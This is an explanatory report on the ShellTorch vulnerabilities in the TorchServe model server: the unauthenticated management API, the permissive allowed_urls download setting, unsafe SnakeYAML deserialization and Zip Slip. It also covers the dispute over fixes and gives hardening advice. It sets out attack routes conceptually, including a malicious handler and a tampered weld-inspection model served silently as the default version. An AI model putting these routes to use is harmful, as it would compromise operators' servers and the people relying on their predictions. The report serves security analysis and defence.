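# ShellTorch: the TorchServe vulnerabilities disclosed by Oligo Security in 2023

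## What TorchServe does and how the flaws came to light

ShellTorch is the name that Oligo Security, an Israeli security firm, gave to a set of flaws in TorchServe, an open-source program that runs machine-learning models and answers requests to them over a network. Oligo made the flaws public on 3 October 2023 in an announcement, *ShellTorch*, which said that an outsider without a password could run code on a TorchServe machine in its default configuration, and could then steal, alter or delete the models there. Amazon and Meta jointly maintained TorchServe. A Meta spokesperson replied in SecurityWeek's *Critical TorchServe Flaws Could Expose AI Infrastructure of Major Companies* that the maintainers had patched the issues in August, "rendering the exploit chain described in this blog post moot". Oligo's researchers held that the August release only added a warning about one of the central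 flaws without fixing it.

### Why a trained model runs behind a server

A trained model takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a prediction, such as the name of the animal in it. Engineers call running a model on new data "inference". An application can load a model and run inference itself, but Oligo Security's *ShellTorch Explained*, a longer technical account that followed the announcement, describes a separate service as the most common arrangement. Inference usually runs on graphics processors or other special hardware, which several applications can share through a separate service. The program that provides this service is a model server, which loads trained models and answers prediction requests over a network.

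PyTorch, a framework that many researchers and companies use to build their models, had no standard model server until 2020. Teams had to write their own, package it, connect it to the network and fit it into whatever system managed their machines, according to *Deploying PyTorch models for inference at scale using TorchServe* by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm. AWS developed TorchServe with Meta (then called Facebook) to spare teams that work. Facebook AI (2020) announced the first, experimental release on 21 April that year.

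The example in PyTorch's *Getting started* classifies a photograph of a kitten. The operator downloads a trained image classifier and packs it into a model archive, the type of file TorchServe loads models from. The operator then puts the archive in a directory called the model store and starts TorchServe. The program loads the model and starts worker processes, by default one for each graphics processor, or one for each ordinary processor if the machine relies on those.

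An application now sends the photograph to port 8080 of the machine, together with the name of the model it wants. (A port is a numbered channel on which a program listens for network traffic.) According to PyTorch's *TorchServe internals*, TorchServe has a frontend in Java, which receives the request and puts it in a queue, and a worker in Python, which picks it up. The worker converts the photograph into the numbers that the model expects, runs the model on them, and converts the result into labels with scores. The frontend sends these back to the application, which never handles the model itself. For the kitten, the labels are "tiger cat" with a score of 0.469, "tabby" with 0.463, "Egyptian cat" with 0.065, and "lynx" and "plastic bag" with much lower scores.

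### The three interfaces

The kitten's photograph went through the inference API, which listens on port 8080. PyTorch's *Inference API* also describes a health check that other systems can use to test whether the server is working. Monitoring software uses the metrics API, on port 8082, to collect data on how many requests the server has answered, how long they took, and how much memory and processor time the machine is using, according to PyTorch's *Metrics API*.

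Most of the ShellTorch dispute concerns the management API, which uses port 8081. It lets an operator add a model while the server is running, change the number of workers assigned to it, check its status, choose which version answers by default, or remove it. Anyone who can reach this API can choose which models the server runs, while someone who can reach only the inference API can just query the models the operator has chosen. TorchServe also offers inference and management over gRPC, on ports 7070 and 7071.

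To add a model, the operator tells TorchServe where to find the model archive. According to PyTorch's *Management API*, the location can be a file already in the model store or a web address from which TorchServe downloads the archive. Using a web address is convenient for companies that keep their models in cloud storage. The allowed_urls setting lists the addresses TorchServe may download from, and by default it accepts every address.

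In 2023 the management API did not authenticate callers. PyTorch's *Advanced configuration* acknowledges that TorchServe "doesn't support authentication natively" and gives this as the reason it accepts only local connections by default. Current documentation also describes access tokens and a switch that disables adding models, but these defaults came later. Kroll (2024), a consultancy that examined TorchServe, expected authentication to become the default only with version 0.11.1.

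### Model archives and handlers

A model archive is a compressed file with the extension .mar. It holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and usually a Python file that defines the model's structure. It may also hold supporting material, such as the table the kitten classifier needs to turn class numbers into names like "tabby". A manifest inside the archive specifies which handler TorchServe should use. Since version 0.8.0, an archive can also include a settings file in YAML, a plain-text format for configuration.

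The handler is the Python code that TorchServe runs to load the model and process requests. TorchServe comes with handlers for common jobs such as classifying images or text, and the kitten example uses one of them. Other models, such as a speech model or a fraud detector, need their own handlers because their inputs and outputs differ. Only the model's author knows how to prepare those inputs and interpret the outputs, so the author writes the handler and packs it into the archive.

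PyTorch's *Custom Service* distinguishes two points at which TorchServe runs the handler's code. When a worker starts, it runs the initialisation part, which normally reads the weights from disk and places the model on a processor. When a prediction request arrives, the worker runs the part that prepares the input, calls the model and formats the answer. Both parts are ordinary Python, so a handler's author could make the initialisation part open other files, start other programs or contact other machines before anyone requests a prediction. Workers can also read all of the server's environment variables unless the operator restricts this access, and operators often keep cloud passwords and keys there.

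Loading a model thus means running its author's code. "TorchServe executes the arbitrary python code packaged in the mar file," the maintainers write in PyTorch's *Security Policy*, which tells operators to audit that code or take archives only from sources they trust. The policy adds that running TorchServe in a container, a sealed-off software environment that many companies use for such programs, does not guarantee isolation from an untrusted archive. This design is reasonable as long as the person who adds models also runs the server, but it becomes dangerous when a stranger can add one. Its safety therefore depends on who can reach the management API and where TorchServe will fetch archives from.

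Oligo's case also involves workflow archives, which are files with the extension .war. TorchServe can chain several models into a workflow, in which the output of one becomes the input of the next. The archive contains a YAML file that describes the chain, and an operator registers the archive through the management API, much as one registers a single model.

### What a binding address decides

Whether a stranger can reach the management API depends first on its binding address, the network address on which the program listens. For example, a company might run TorchServe on a rented cloud machine that has a private address inside the company's network and a public address on the internet. Three people try to list the models on port 8081: an administrator logged in to the machine, a colleague in the office, and a stranger abroad.

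If the management API listens on 127.0.0.1, only the administrator gets an answer. That address, also called "localhost", always refers to the machine on which a program is running, and the operating system does not pass outside traffic to it. If the operator changes the setting, a single line in a configuration file, to 0.0.0.0, TorchServe listens on every network the machine is on. The colleague and the stranger can then get the list too, unless a firewall blocks them, and they can also add a model because the interface requires no password.

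Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 refers to the container itself, not the host machine, so a program listening on that address cannot receive requests from outside the container. Container images therefore tend to use 0.0.0.0 internally, and the operator chooses which of the host's addresses will forward traffic to the container when starting it. An operator who forwards port 8081 without specifying an address may open it to every network.

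All three interfaces default to 127.0.0.1, and PyTorch's *TorchServe REST API* states that the inference and management APIs are accessible only from localhost unless someone changes the setting. But when Oligo's researchers followed the official installation guide, they got a server listening on 0.0.0.0.

### The security terms

Oligo reported two flaws that could lead to remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs their own code on someone else's machine over a network. RCE is usually the worst outcome a flaw can have, because the attacker can then do whatever the compromised program could do.

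Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw that lets an outsider make a server fetch an address the outsider chooses. In many programs, the harm is that the server can reach internal machines that the outsider cannot. The more serious harm in TorchServe comes from the model archives it fetches, because they contain code.

Unsafe deserialization means turning stored data back into program objects without restricting which objects may be created. Creating some objects immediately triggers actions, so an attacker who controls the data can cause code to run. TorchServe read its YAML files with SnakeYAML, a widely used Java library that allows unsafe deserialization unless the programmer chooses its safer mode.

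A CVE is a public identifier that vendors, researchers and customers use to refer to the same vulnerability. The SSRF flaw in TorchServe is CVE-2023-43654. The deserialization flaw is CVE-2022-1471, an older identifier issued for SnakeYAML.

CVSS rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Assessors use fixed criteria: whether the attack works over a network, how complex it is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, whether a user has to do something, and how badly the attack damages the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. In its advisory, AWS scored the deserialization flaw 9.9, judging that the attack works over a network, is simple, needs only low privileges and no action by a user, and does high damage to all three. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in Python TorchServe Library* (2023) gives the same flaw a score of 9.8.

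### The parties and TorchServe's reach

Oligo researchers Idan Levcovich, Guy Kaplan and Gal Elbaz wrote up the findings. Elbaz is also the firm's co-founder and chief technology officer, according to Dark Reading's *Critical 'ShellTorch' Flaws Light Up Open Source AI Users, Like Google*. Oligo sells software that monitors running applications and flags insecure behaviour, and it used the announcement to promote that product. It therefore had a commercial interest in a large and alarming estimate. Its technical findings are less open to doubt because anyone with TorchServe could check them.

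Meta and Amazon jointly maintained TorchServe. Meta had also created PyTorch, which by 2023 belonged to the Linux Foundation. AWS supplied TorchServe to its own customers in SageMaker, its machine-learning service, and in Deep Learning Containers (DLCs), ready-made software images that include machine-learning tools, so it had to warn those customers about a program it helped to maintain.

In October 2023, Oligo reported that TorchServe had more than 30,000 downloads a month from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, and more than a million total downloads from DockerHub, a store of container images. In the later write-up, the PyPI figure was 47,000 a month. Oligo named Walmart, Amazon, OpenAI, Tesla, Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud and Intel among TorchServe's commercial users. It also listed projects built on TorchServe, including Kubeflow, MLflow, KServe and AWS Neuron.

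These numbers indicate little beyond popularity. One company's automated systems may download the same package many times a day, and a download does not show that anyone left a server running or that strangers could reach it. Oligo also called TorchServe "dominant in the research world", citing the use of PyTorch in over 90% of machine-learning papers, but a researcher can use PyTorch for years without needing a model server. Oligo counted more than 450,000 downloads of PyTorch itself in a single day. The list of projects and cloud services is better supported, since PyTorch names most of them on TorchServe's project page, along with accounts by Walmart and Amazon's advertising business of how they used TorchServe.

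### From private report to public announcement

Oligo first reported the problems to the maintainers at AWS and Meta on 23 July 2023. According to Oligo's timeline, AWS replied on 1 August, Oligo sent its full report on 7 August, and the maintainers acknowledged the issue on 12 August. They released a new version of TorchServe later that month. On 28 September, MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE list, published CVE-2023-43654.

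AWS warned its customers on Monday, 2 October, in *Reported TorchServe Issue (CVE-2023-43654)* (2023), and thanked Oligo for disclosing the issue responsibly. Oligo published its announcement the next day, 72 days after its first report, and Google issued an advisory to its users at the same time. Oligo initially withheld the technical details at the request of Amazon and Meta, to give operators time to update.

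## Oligo's case: how an outsider could take over a model server

In its later write-up, Oligo Security published the details of the attack that it had withheld in October 2023. To take over a server, its researchers had to put their own file on it and make TorchServe run code from that file. They could deliver the file through the management API and then run the code in two ways, one of which was a normal part of loading a model.

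### The open management API

The documentation said that the server allowed only local access, but Oligo's researchers ended up with an open server when they followed the installation guide. They traced the difference to config.properties, a configuration file in the project that set the addresses of all three interfaces to 0.0.0.0. The start-up script in the Docker image always printed 127.0.0.1 as the management address, so an operator who checked the start-up messages would have seen a local address even though the server accepted outside connections.

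Oligo's statement that TorchServe exposed the management interface "by default" is true of the supplied Docker image and the settings in the installation guide, but not of TorchServe's built-in settings. According to PyTorch, TorchServe uses a configuration file that the operator specifies, or else a config.properties file in the folder where it starts. If it finds neither, it uses its built-in settings, which keep the management API private by putting it on 127.0.0.1. The Docker image and the guide's settings put it on 0.0.0.0 instead.

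A TorchServe developer confirmed the point about the guide and the Docker examples soon after the disclosure. In *ShellTorch Patch Availability*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, Bruce Monroe of Intel's security response team asked when a full fix would arrive. The developer answered that in the documentation and the Docker examples "we no longer use 0.0.0.0", and linked to a change that bound the container's ports to localhost on the host machine. Listening on 0.0.0.0 is normal inside a container, so the Docker examples were dangerous mainly because they also opened the port on host addresses other than localhost.

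Oligo also found the setting outside TorchServe's own image, in the Deep Learning Containers that Amazon and Google supplied, in KServe, and in deployments on the large cloud providers' Kubernetes services, which run containers for customers. Customers who managed these deployments themselves inherited the open interface. Amazon's and Google's fully managed services had additional controls, which Oligo said reduced the exposure.

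Because the API required no credentials, anyone who could reach port 8081 could do damage without exploiting another flaw. They could remove the models, which would have taken a company's prediction service offline. According to PyTorch, they could also look up where each model's archive came from.

Gal Elbaz of Oligo told Dark Reading that configuring the management interface correctly "does close the major attack vector", but that others remained. Oligo's write-up mentions attacks on services that listen only on localhost, which many developers assume are unreachable from the internet. For example, a web page open in a browser on the same machine can sometimes send requests to such a service. Oligo described no attack of this kind on TorchServe, so the warning is reasonable but adds little evidence that TorchServe was insecure.

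### A download check that accepted every address

Oligo believed the option to fetch archives from web addresses was meant mainly for models in Amazon's S3 cloud storage. Operators could use allowed_urls to limit downloads to such locations, but its default pattern matched every web address and every local file.

An outsider could put an archive on their own web server and send TorchServe the archive's address. TorchServe would then download the archive and save it in the model store. This is the SSRF flaw, CVE-2023-43654. According to its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the flaw let third parties "invoke remote HTTP download requests and write files to the disk" in versions 0.1.0 to 0.8.1.

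Oligo also objected to where the setting was documented. The maintainers listed allowed_urls under "Other properties", among thread counts, queue sizes and time-outs, in a group they described as mostly for performance tuning. Encryption, binding addresses and the protection of environment variables each had their own heading. An operator securing a server could easily have read those sections and missed the setting that controlled whose code the server would accept.

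Oligo and the maintainers disagreed mainly about whether this default was a flaw or a convenience that operators had to restrict themselves. Oligo's position is strongest when the default is considered together with the open management API. Accepting any address is tolerable if only the operator can make the request, but the Docker image let anyone who could reach port 8081 make it.

### Settings files that could create Java objects

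A workflow archive contains a YAML file and a Python handler. In the example in PyTorch's *TorchServe Workflows*, the YAML file specifies four models, the number of workers for each, and the order in which data passes through them. A program needs to read only text, numbers and lists from such a file.

A YAML file can name a Java class, and SnakeYAML's ordinary mode would create an object of whatever class the file named. NVD's *CVE-2022-1471* recommends a restricted mode, SafeConstructor, for content from untrusted sources. A program expecting the number of workers would reject any other kind of object, but GitLab's *CVE-2022-1471* (2022) explains that SnakeYAML raised the error only after it had processed the malicious content. By then the object existed, and any action that its creation triggered had already happened.

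This weakness in SnakeYAML had been public for almost eight months when Oligo first wrote to the maintainers. The entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2022-1471* (2022), gives a publication date of 1 December 2022. Oligo discovered that TorchServe used version 1.31 of the library in its unsafe mode, on files that a stranger could supply. The researchers found this mistake in three places in TorchServe's code and concentrated on the one that reads a workflow's settings file. PyTorch confirms that TorchServe reads that file when registering a workflow, so a single request to the management API was enough to reach the unsafe code.

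Oligo's attack used a Java component that loads more Java code from a web address when a program creates it. A settings file that named this component made TorchServe download a second file from the attacker and run it. The maintainers accepted the finding and thanked Oligo in their advisory, which lists versions 0.3.0 to 0.8.1 as affected. The open-source vulnerability database OSV republishes the advisory as *TorchServe Pre-Auth Remote Code Execution* (2023).

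### Two routes from an archive to running code

Once TorchServe had fetched a stranger's archive, the stranger could get code to run through the handler or through the settings file.

The handler route relies on TorchServe working as designed. The attacker writes a handler whose initialisation code opens a connection through which the attacker can type commands. This code runs as soon as TorchServe starts a worker for the new model. TorchServe starts at least one worker for each model in a workflow unless the workflow's settings specify otherwise. For a model registered on its own, it starts none at first unless the registration request asks for them. Oligo called this route "even easier" than the other because it needs only two weaknesses: a management API that the attacker can reach without credentials, and an allowed_urls setting that accepts the attacker's address.

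The settings-file route needs both of those and TorchServe's unsafe use of SnakeYAML. The attacker's code runs earlier on this route, in the Java frontend, while TorchServe is still processing the registration and before it starts a worker. An operator who finds a failed registration in the server's records cannot conclude that the attack failed, because the code may have run before the error occurred. The security company Rapid7 independently described the same chain in *PyTorch Model Server Registration and Deserialization RCE* (2023), using an ordinary model archive to carry the YAML file.

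Switching SnakeYAML to its restricted mode therefore closes the settings-file route but leaves the handler route open. In its October announcement, Oligo said that the SSRF flaw was an attack "by itself" as well as a way to reach the deserialization flaw. But it said little about the handler, and a reader could easily have concluded that an attacker needed all three weaknesses.

### Archives that wrote files outside their folder

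Oligo's later write-up added a fourth flaw, of a type security engineers call "Zip Slip". Each file in a model or workflow archive has a path that determines where it is unpacked, and the path can include steps up to a parent folder. TorchServe did not check that the path stayed inside the model's folder, so an archive could place a file anywhere the TorchServe process had permission to write. An attacker could use this flaw to overwrite a Python file elsewhere on the machine and wait for a program to load it.

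This flaw has its own identifier, CVE-2023-48299. NVD's entry, published on 21 November 2023, lists the affected versions as 0.1.0 up to, but not including, 0.9.0. Version 0.9.0 checks every path before unpacking. The maintainers' advisory on OSV credits Oligo with reporting the flaw.

An outsider who could already get a handler to run gained little from this flaw, because a handler can write files too. The flaw was more useful against an operator who checked handlers before running them. The advisory warns that it could help someone hide harmful code in a public model. An operator could download a model from the internet, read its handler and find nothing wrong, while the harmful code sat in another file in the archive. That file's path could place it among the machine's own Python programs when TorchServe unpacked the archive.

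### What control of the server allows

The way TorchServe works supports Oligo's statement that an attacker could steal, alter or delete models and the data passing through the server. A worker has to read a model's weights from disk to load them, so an attacker's code running with the same permissions can read the file and send a copy elsewhere. The weights may be among the most valuable property of a company that has spent heavily on training.

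Reading requests and replies takes slightly more work. PyTorch explains that a handler receives only the requests to its own model. To read other models' traffic, an attacker must alter their handlers or interfere with the frontend, which all requests pass through. An attacker who got in through the settings file already has code in the frontend.

An attacker could also use the server to reach the rest of a company's systems, and Oligo expected attackers to do so, especially where a company had few internal restrictions. Cloud credentials make this easier. The maintainers tell operators who serve encrypted models from Amazon's storage to put their AWS keys in environment variables. Those operators might therefore have left the keys within reach of any handler, unless the blacklist_env_vars setting hid them from the workers. How far an attacker would get depends on what the keys permit and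 what the machine can reach. Oligo described the server's privileges as "high", but they vary by installation.

Replacing a model may be the hardest of these attacks to notice. One of Oligo's examples was a model that inspects welds on new vehicles. A factory might photograph 10,000 welds a day. Its inspection program would send each photograph to TorchServe with the model's name and get back "sound" or "defective". On a normal day, the model might mark 50 welds as defective, and workers would pull those parts from the line.

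An attacker who controls the server copies the model's archive and changes only the handler. The new handler runs the genuine model on every photograph but changes every second "defective" result to "sound" before replying. The attacker registers the altered archive as version 2.0 of the same model, gives it workers and uses the management API to make it the default. The inspection program requests the model by name, not version, so its next photograph goes to version 2.0. Replies arrive in the usual format and at about the usual speed. The factory now rejects 25 welds a day instead of 50, a drop that a manager might attribute to better welding, and the other 25 bad welds leave in finished vehicles.

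The factory could discover the change by listing all versions of the model, since version 2.0 would appear beside the original. An attacker who could edit files on the server might avoid this detection by altering version 1.0's handler in place. A more reliable check would be to send the server photographs of welds that inspectors know are defective and count how many it flags.

Oligo also mentioned a self-driving car that fails to detect obstacles and a customer-service chatbot that gives harmful advice. It cited Air Canada to show what wrong answers can cost a company, although no attacker was involved in that case. The airline had to compensate a customer after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. Oligo argued more broadly that the damage grows with the number of decisions a company leaves to a model without a person checking them, and the welding example supports this.

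### What Oligo tested and what it inferred

The evidence for remote code execution is strong. Oligo published a demonstration that carries out the attack on TorchServe in Docker, and the maintainers' advisories describe the same weaknesses. Anyone with an old version of TorchServe can repeat the test on their own machine.

Oligo's claims about other people's servers are harder to assess. In its October announcement, Oligo said that its researchers were "able to compromise TorchServe servers around the world", and in its later write-up it described complete access to thousands of them. Oligo said it found these servers with a scan that sent an empty request to the management API and recognised the characteristic reply. Such a reply shows that outsiders can reach the interface, but not that anyone ran code on the machine. Oligo did not say how many servers its researchers had run code on or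 what they found there.

Oligo also gave no example of a criminal using the flaws. Vumetric's *Trio of TorchServe flaws means PyTorch users need an urgent upgrade* (2023), which reproduces a report by The Register, noted that none of the three companies involved had seen any sign of exploitation at the time of the announcement. The stolen models, faulty welds and misled cars were Oligo's projections of what an attacker could do with control of a server. Oligo did not report carrying out any of them against a working business.

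Oligo's researchers also uploaded a model with a malicious YAML file to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that the site did not scan the file for security problems at the time. Oligo wrote that it "could have infected many end users" but stopped there to avoid harming the site's credibility. For the file to do harm, someone would still have had to download the model and load it in a program that read YAML unsafely, as TorchServe did up to version 0.8.1.

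The test does point to a danger separate from the attack on port 8081. If an operator picks a malicious model from a public site and loads it, the model's code will run even if the management API is closed to every outsider.

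## The maintainers' case, and whether the fixes closed the route

TorchServe's maintainers expected operators to keep malicious models out. In their advisory on the SSRF flaw, reproduced in NIST's *CVE-2023-43654 Detail*, they call the user "responsible for configuring both the allowed_urls and specifying the model URL". On this view, TorchServe's one clear bug was its unsafe use of SnakeYAML, which the August release removed. Oligo disagreed about allowed_urls. The release kept that setting's permissive default and added a warning.

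### The case for calling TorchServe patched

The maintainers fixed the SnakeYAML vulnerability quickly. According to Oligo Security, they had a fix in the main code on 8 August 2023, the day after Oligo sent its full report, and released it in version 0.8.2 on 28 August. Operators who updated promptly had the fix five weeks before Oligo went public. Meta's spokesperson could cite this early release when calling the exploit chain "moot". AWS told its customers that version 0.8.2 "resolves these issues", naming both CVEs.

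Intel's security team was less sure that version 0.8.2 fixed the SSRF flaw. Monroe pointed out on PyTorch's forum that for this flaw the release "just does a warning", and said Intel did not want to patch twice. The TorchServe developer replied that the release had patched "all the major issues" and that the complaint about a warning referred to missing documentation changes, which the team had since made. The team had moved the examples off 0.0.0.0, written new advice on securing Docker, and begun recommending 0.8.2 in its security policy.

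Those changes made new installations safer, but they did not address Monroe's warning about allowed_urls, because TorchServe still accepted every address by default. The developer announced version 0.9.0 for mid-October without saying that it would change this default.

In 2024, Kroll offered a broader defence, calling the missing authentication and the ways to run code through a model "hard to classify" as vulnerabilities because the program was designed to work that way. It said model servers commonly leave out authentication because checking credentials on every request could slow predictions too much. Any server that loads new models on request has a similar weakness, and Kroll compared loading an outsider's model to running an unknown program.

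But Kroll also expected operators to open these interfaces, because the application often runs on a different machine from the model server. An operator can open only the inference API, but an operator in a hurry may open all the interfaces.

The design argument depends on the documented protections being in place. It is fair to hold operators responsible for overriding a safe default, but TorchServe's own Docker image and installation guide had already overridden it for them. Speed is also a weak reason for leaving the management interface without a password, since operators add models far less often than applications request predictions. The maintainers have a stronger case on allowed_urls, because they had documented the default and an operator could change it with one line of configuration.

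### What version 0.8.2 changed

Safety, a company that tracks Python packages, reproduces the release notes for 0.8.2, which list two changes relevant to ShellTorch: an upgrade to SnakeYAML 2 and a warning when allowed_urls has its default value. The upgrade closed the settings-file route, but a warning could not close the handler route.

On 4 October, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore told organisations that the update "does not resolve CVE-2023-43654". It advised them to configure the management interface correctly and to accept models only from trusted domains. The agency listed Oligo's announcement among its references, so it may not have reached this view independently, but the maintainers' release notes support it.

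NIST's official vulnerability record lists "no known workarounds", although restricting allowed_urls is one. It also gives 0.8.1 as the last affected version, so a security scanner that only compares version numbers would pass a 0.8.2 server that still fetches archives from anywhere.

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describes the warning accurately, but its entry of 3 October 2023 also states that version 0.8.2 changed the management API's default address to 127.0.0.1. The release notes list no such change. Oligo Security dates the change to 2 October, five weeks after the release, and the developer on the forum described the address changes as later work on documentation and examples. Google's statement is probably wrong, and an operator who relied on it could have upgraded and left port 8081 open. Even a new default would not have protected an operator whose configuration file still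 contained 0.0.0.0, because TorchServe uses the address in the file.

Companies that collected their own metrics on versions 0.6.1 to 0.8.1 also had to change a call in their code when they upgraded to 0.8.2.

The update was still worth installing. Soon after the disclosure, Rapid7 added an attack on TorchServe to Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing security. The attack relied on SnakeYAML, and version 0.8.2 would have stopped it. Gal Elbaz of Oligo told Dark Reading that the update had "dramatically reduced the exposure". But an attacker who knew about the handler could still get around the fix.

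### Why the cloud services gave different answers

AWS updated its Deep Learning Containers in September 2023. In a bulletin on 2 October, it told customers to update PyTorch inference containers released before 11 September if they ran them on EC2, its rented machines, or on EKS or ECS, its container services. AWS wrote that customers who used the containers through SageMaker were "not affected", without giving a reason, but Oligo Security listed "self-managed Amazon AWS SageMaker" among the vulnerable services.

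Google supplied containers with the unsafe address setting, but said that its own platform, then called Vertex AI, did not expose their management API. It therefore told customers with models deployed there that they did not need to do anything. Customers who ran the same containers elsewhere had to close the management API, restrict allowed_urls and upgrade. Google promised fixed containers by 13 October.

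SageMaker probably worked in a similar way. The maintainers' advisory on OSV lists new SageMaker images containing version 0.8.2, which suggests that the old ones contained the vulnerable code even though AWS considered its customers safe. Both can be true if "self-managed" meant running Amazon's image without the managed service's extra controls. In that case, the managed service ran the same software but blocked outsiders from reaching it.

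### Two more flaws and a change of defaults

In 2024 Kroll found two flaws that affected even operators who had followed the October 2023 advice. AWS's *Issue with PyTorch TorchServe* (2024), published on 18 July, lists versions 0.3.0 to 0.10.0 as affected. The maintainers had already fixed both flaws in version 0.11.0, released in May (PyTorch, 2024).

CVE-2024-35199 concerned gRPC, the second way of reaching the inference and management functions. When an operator ran TorchServe without Docker, it opened the gRPC ports, 7070 and 7071, on every network by default. An operator could therefore restrict the management API on port 8081 to 127.0.0.1 and still expose the same functions on port 7071. The defensive steps from Oligo, Google and Singapore did not mention gRPC. The flaw weakens the maintainers' defence because these two ports were not limited to local access as promised, even when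 the operator had made no mistake.

CVE-2024-35198 let a caller bypass allowed_urls. Kroll tested a server that accepted archives only from one local folder, and requested a file elsewhere on the disk through a path that led out of that folder. TorchServe returned an error, but it had already copied the file into the model store. A second request could then load the file, because TorchServe didn't apply the allowed_urls check to files already in the store. In this test the attacker needed a malicious archive to be on the machine already, so the flaw was less useful to an outside attacker than the original default.

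Version 0.11.1, released on 18 July 2024, went further than any earlier release. It changed, for everyone, two behaviours that the maintainers had long treated as the operator's concern. TorchServe now creates a file of access tokens when it starts and rejects calls without the right one, according to PyTorch. It also refuses to register or delete models once it is running. PyTorch's *Model API Control* explains that the server loads the models the operator names at start-up and answers later registration requests with an error. Either control would have stopped a stranger from using the ShellTorch routes.

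Kroll reported a third change, that 0.11.1 would refuse remote models until the operator configured allowed_urls, but the other evidence contradicts this. The release notes mention no such change. PyTorch's final security policy says that TorchServe accepts models from all URLs by default, in the same list that describes the new tokens. PyTorch's final configuration guide gives the same default, though the guide is less reliable because it still says that TorchServe has no authentication of its own.

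Kroll may have described a plan that the maintainers dropped in favour of blocking registration altogether. With default settings the result is the same, since the server accepts no remote models while it is running. But if an operator switches registration back on, TorchServe will fetch archives from any address unless the operator has also restricted allowed_urls.

### Four servers compared

The table applies these changes to four servers. Each runs directly on a machine with a public address and no firewall, and the attacker is a stranger without a token. On the third server, allowed_urls accepts only a storage location that the company controls.

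| Server | Handler route | Settings-file route | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8.1, management API on 0.0.0.0, default allowed_urls | Open | Open | A stranger can make the server fetch an archive, and TorchServe reads YAML unsafely. |
| 0.8.2, same settings | Open | Closed | The new SnakeYAML blocks the dangerous objects, but TorchServe still fetches the archive and runs its handler. |
| 0.8.2, management API on 127.0.0.1, allowed_urls restricted | Closed | Closed | Port 8081 is private. Port 7071 is still open, but the server will not fetch the stranger's archive. |
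| 0.11.1, default settings | Closed | Closed | All interfaces are local, calls need a token, and the server refuses new models while running. |

Meta's description of "the exploit chain" as "moot" is accurate only if it refers to the chain that ended in SnakeYAML. The operator of the second server had installed the release Meta recommended, but a stranger could still take over the machine with the same kind of request and a different archive. AWS's claim, "resolves these issues", has the same problem, because its bulletin named the SSRF flaw but did not tell customers to restrict allowed_urls.

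The third server differs from the second only in its settings, which closed the handler route. They would also have blocked both routes on version 0.8.1. A stranger could still use port 7071 to remove the third server's models and take its predictions offline, which is a good reason to upgrade to 0.11.0 or later.

### Running TorchServe after the end of maintenance

The maintainers published their last release, version 0.12.0, on 30 September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software. They archived the repository, which made it read-only, between 6 and 11 August 2025, judging by the dates in a later Ecosyste.ms record. That record also shows 444 open issues. In a notice on the project page, PyTorch rules out further updates, including security patches, and warns that "vulnerabilities may not be addressed".

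The SnakeYAML flaw illustrates the risk, because removing it required an upgrade by the maintainers. If someone finds a comparable flaw in one of TorchServe's libraries today, each operator will have to learn of it, replace the library and test the result without the maintainers' help.

An operator who still runs TorchServe should check the following:

- The version should be 0.12.0. The security policy still marks 0.11.1 as "supported", but the maintenance notice overrides that.
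- The configuration should contain `management_address=http://127.0.0.1:8081` and `grpc_management_address=127.0.0.1`. With Docker, the command that starts the container matters more, because the image exposes all five ports and the operator decides which host addresses lead to them. Trying to connect from another machine is the surest test.
- `allowed_urls` should name the company's own storage as narrowly as possible. The example in PyTorch's guide includes `https://s3.amazonaws.com/.*`, which also matches storage that other Amazon customers control, possibly including an attacker. An operator who sets the value through an environment variable must add `use_env_allowed_urls=true` to the configuration file, or TorchServe will ignore it.
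- Registration should be off, with `enable_model_api=false`. The start-up command needs checking too, because the option `--enable-model-api` overrides that line.
- Tokens should be on. The project page's own examples for serving language models include `--disable_token_auth`, so anyone who copied them has a server that does not ask for tokens.
- `blacklist_env_vars` should hide cloud keys and passwords from the workers. Kroll tested this setting and found that it worked.

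None of these settings makes an untrusted archive safe to load. Reading the handler is not enough to check an archive, because Kroll also hid code in a model's weights. PyTorch can store weights in pickle, a Python format whose files can run code when a program opens them.

Migration would solve the problem of missing patches. HKU SPACE's *Simplify and support your TorchServe workloads using Ray Serve Deep Learning Containers*, a repost of an article by AWS engineers, recommends Ray Serve, another open-source model server. AWS supplies Ray Serve in containers, tests the components together and, according to AWS's *ML Serving using Ray DLC*, patches them continuously. AWS benefits when customers choose its containers, but it accurately describes the work that falls on TorchServe's remaining users. Migrating also removes the need for model archives and the config.properties file, but engineers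 have to rewrite their handlers as ordinary Python classes.

A new server can still have flaws of the same kind. Arghire (2026) reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that in August 2026 attackers were using an SSRF flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning models, to steal cloud credentials. MLflow's users could at least expect a fix from its maintainers, but they would still have to keep its interfaces off the public internet and limit what its cloud credentials allow, as TorchServe's operators do.

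## How many servers were exposed and how serious the flaws were

Oligo Security gave two different figures for the number of TorchServe servers reachable from the internet in 2023. Its October announcement mentions "thousands of vulnerable instances" in the opening and "tens of thousands of exposed instances" in the summary. According to Oligo's later write-up, the thousands came from a search of Censys, a company that scans the internet and keeps a searchable record of the replies. The tens of thousands were IP addresses found with what Oligo called "a simple IP scanner". Oligo did not explain why the two figures differ.

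### How Oligo found the servers

TorchServe answers an empty request to its management API with error 405, which means that kind of request is not allowed. Oligo Security considered the wording of this error distinctive enough to identify the program. Censys had already stored replies from machines around the world, so Oligo only had to search them for the exact text. The scanner presumably looked for the same reply. Oligo did not say which addresses the scanner tried, when it ran, or whether it counted a machine with several addresses more than once.

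The Censys search matches the text on any port. If the inference API on port 8080 returns the same error, the results also included servers that exposed only that port, through which an outsider cannot add a model. Oligo did not say whether it had ruled this out.

Oligo published no list of addresses and no exact total with either post. Someone with access to Censys's records from 2023 could repeat the search and check the lower figure, but readers have to trust Oligo for the higher one. Oligo also had a commercial interest in the higher figure. Its October post cites "tens of thousands of impacted instances" to introduce the company's free checking tool, and offers private briefings.

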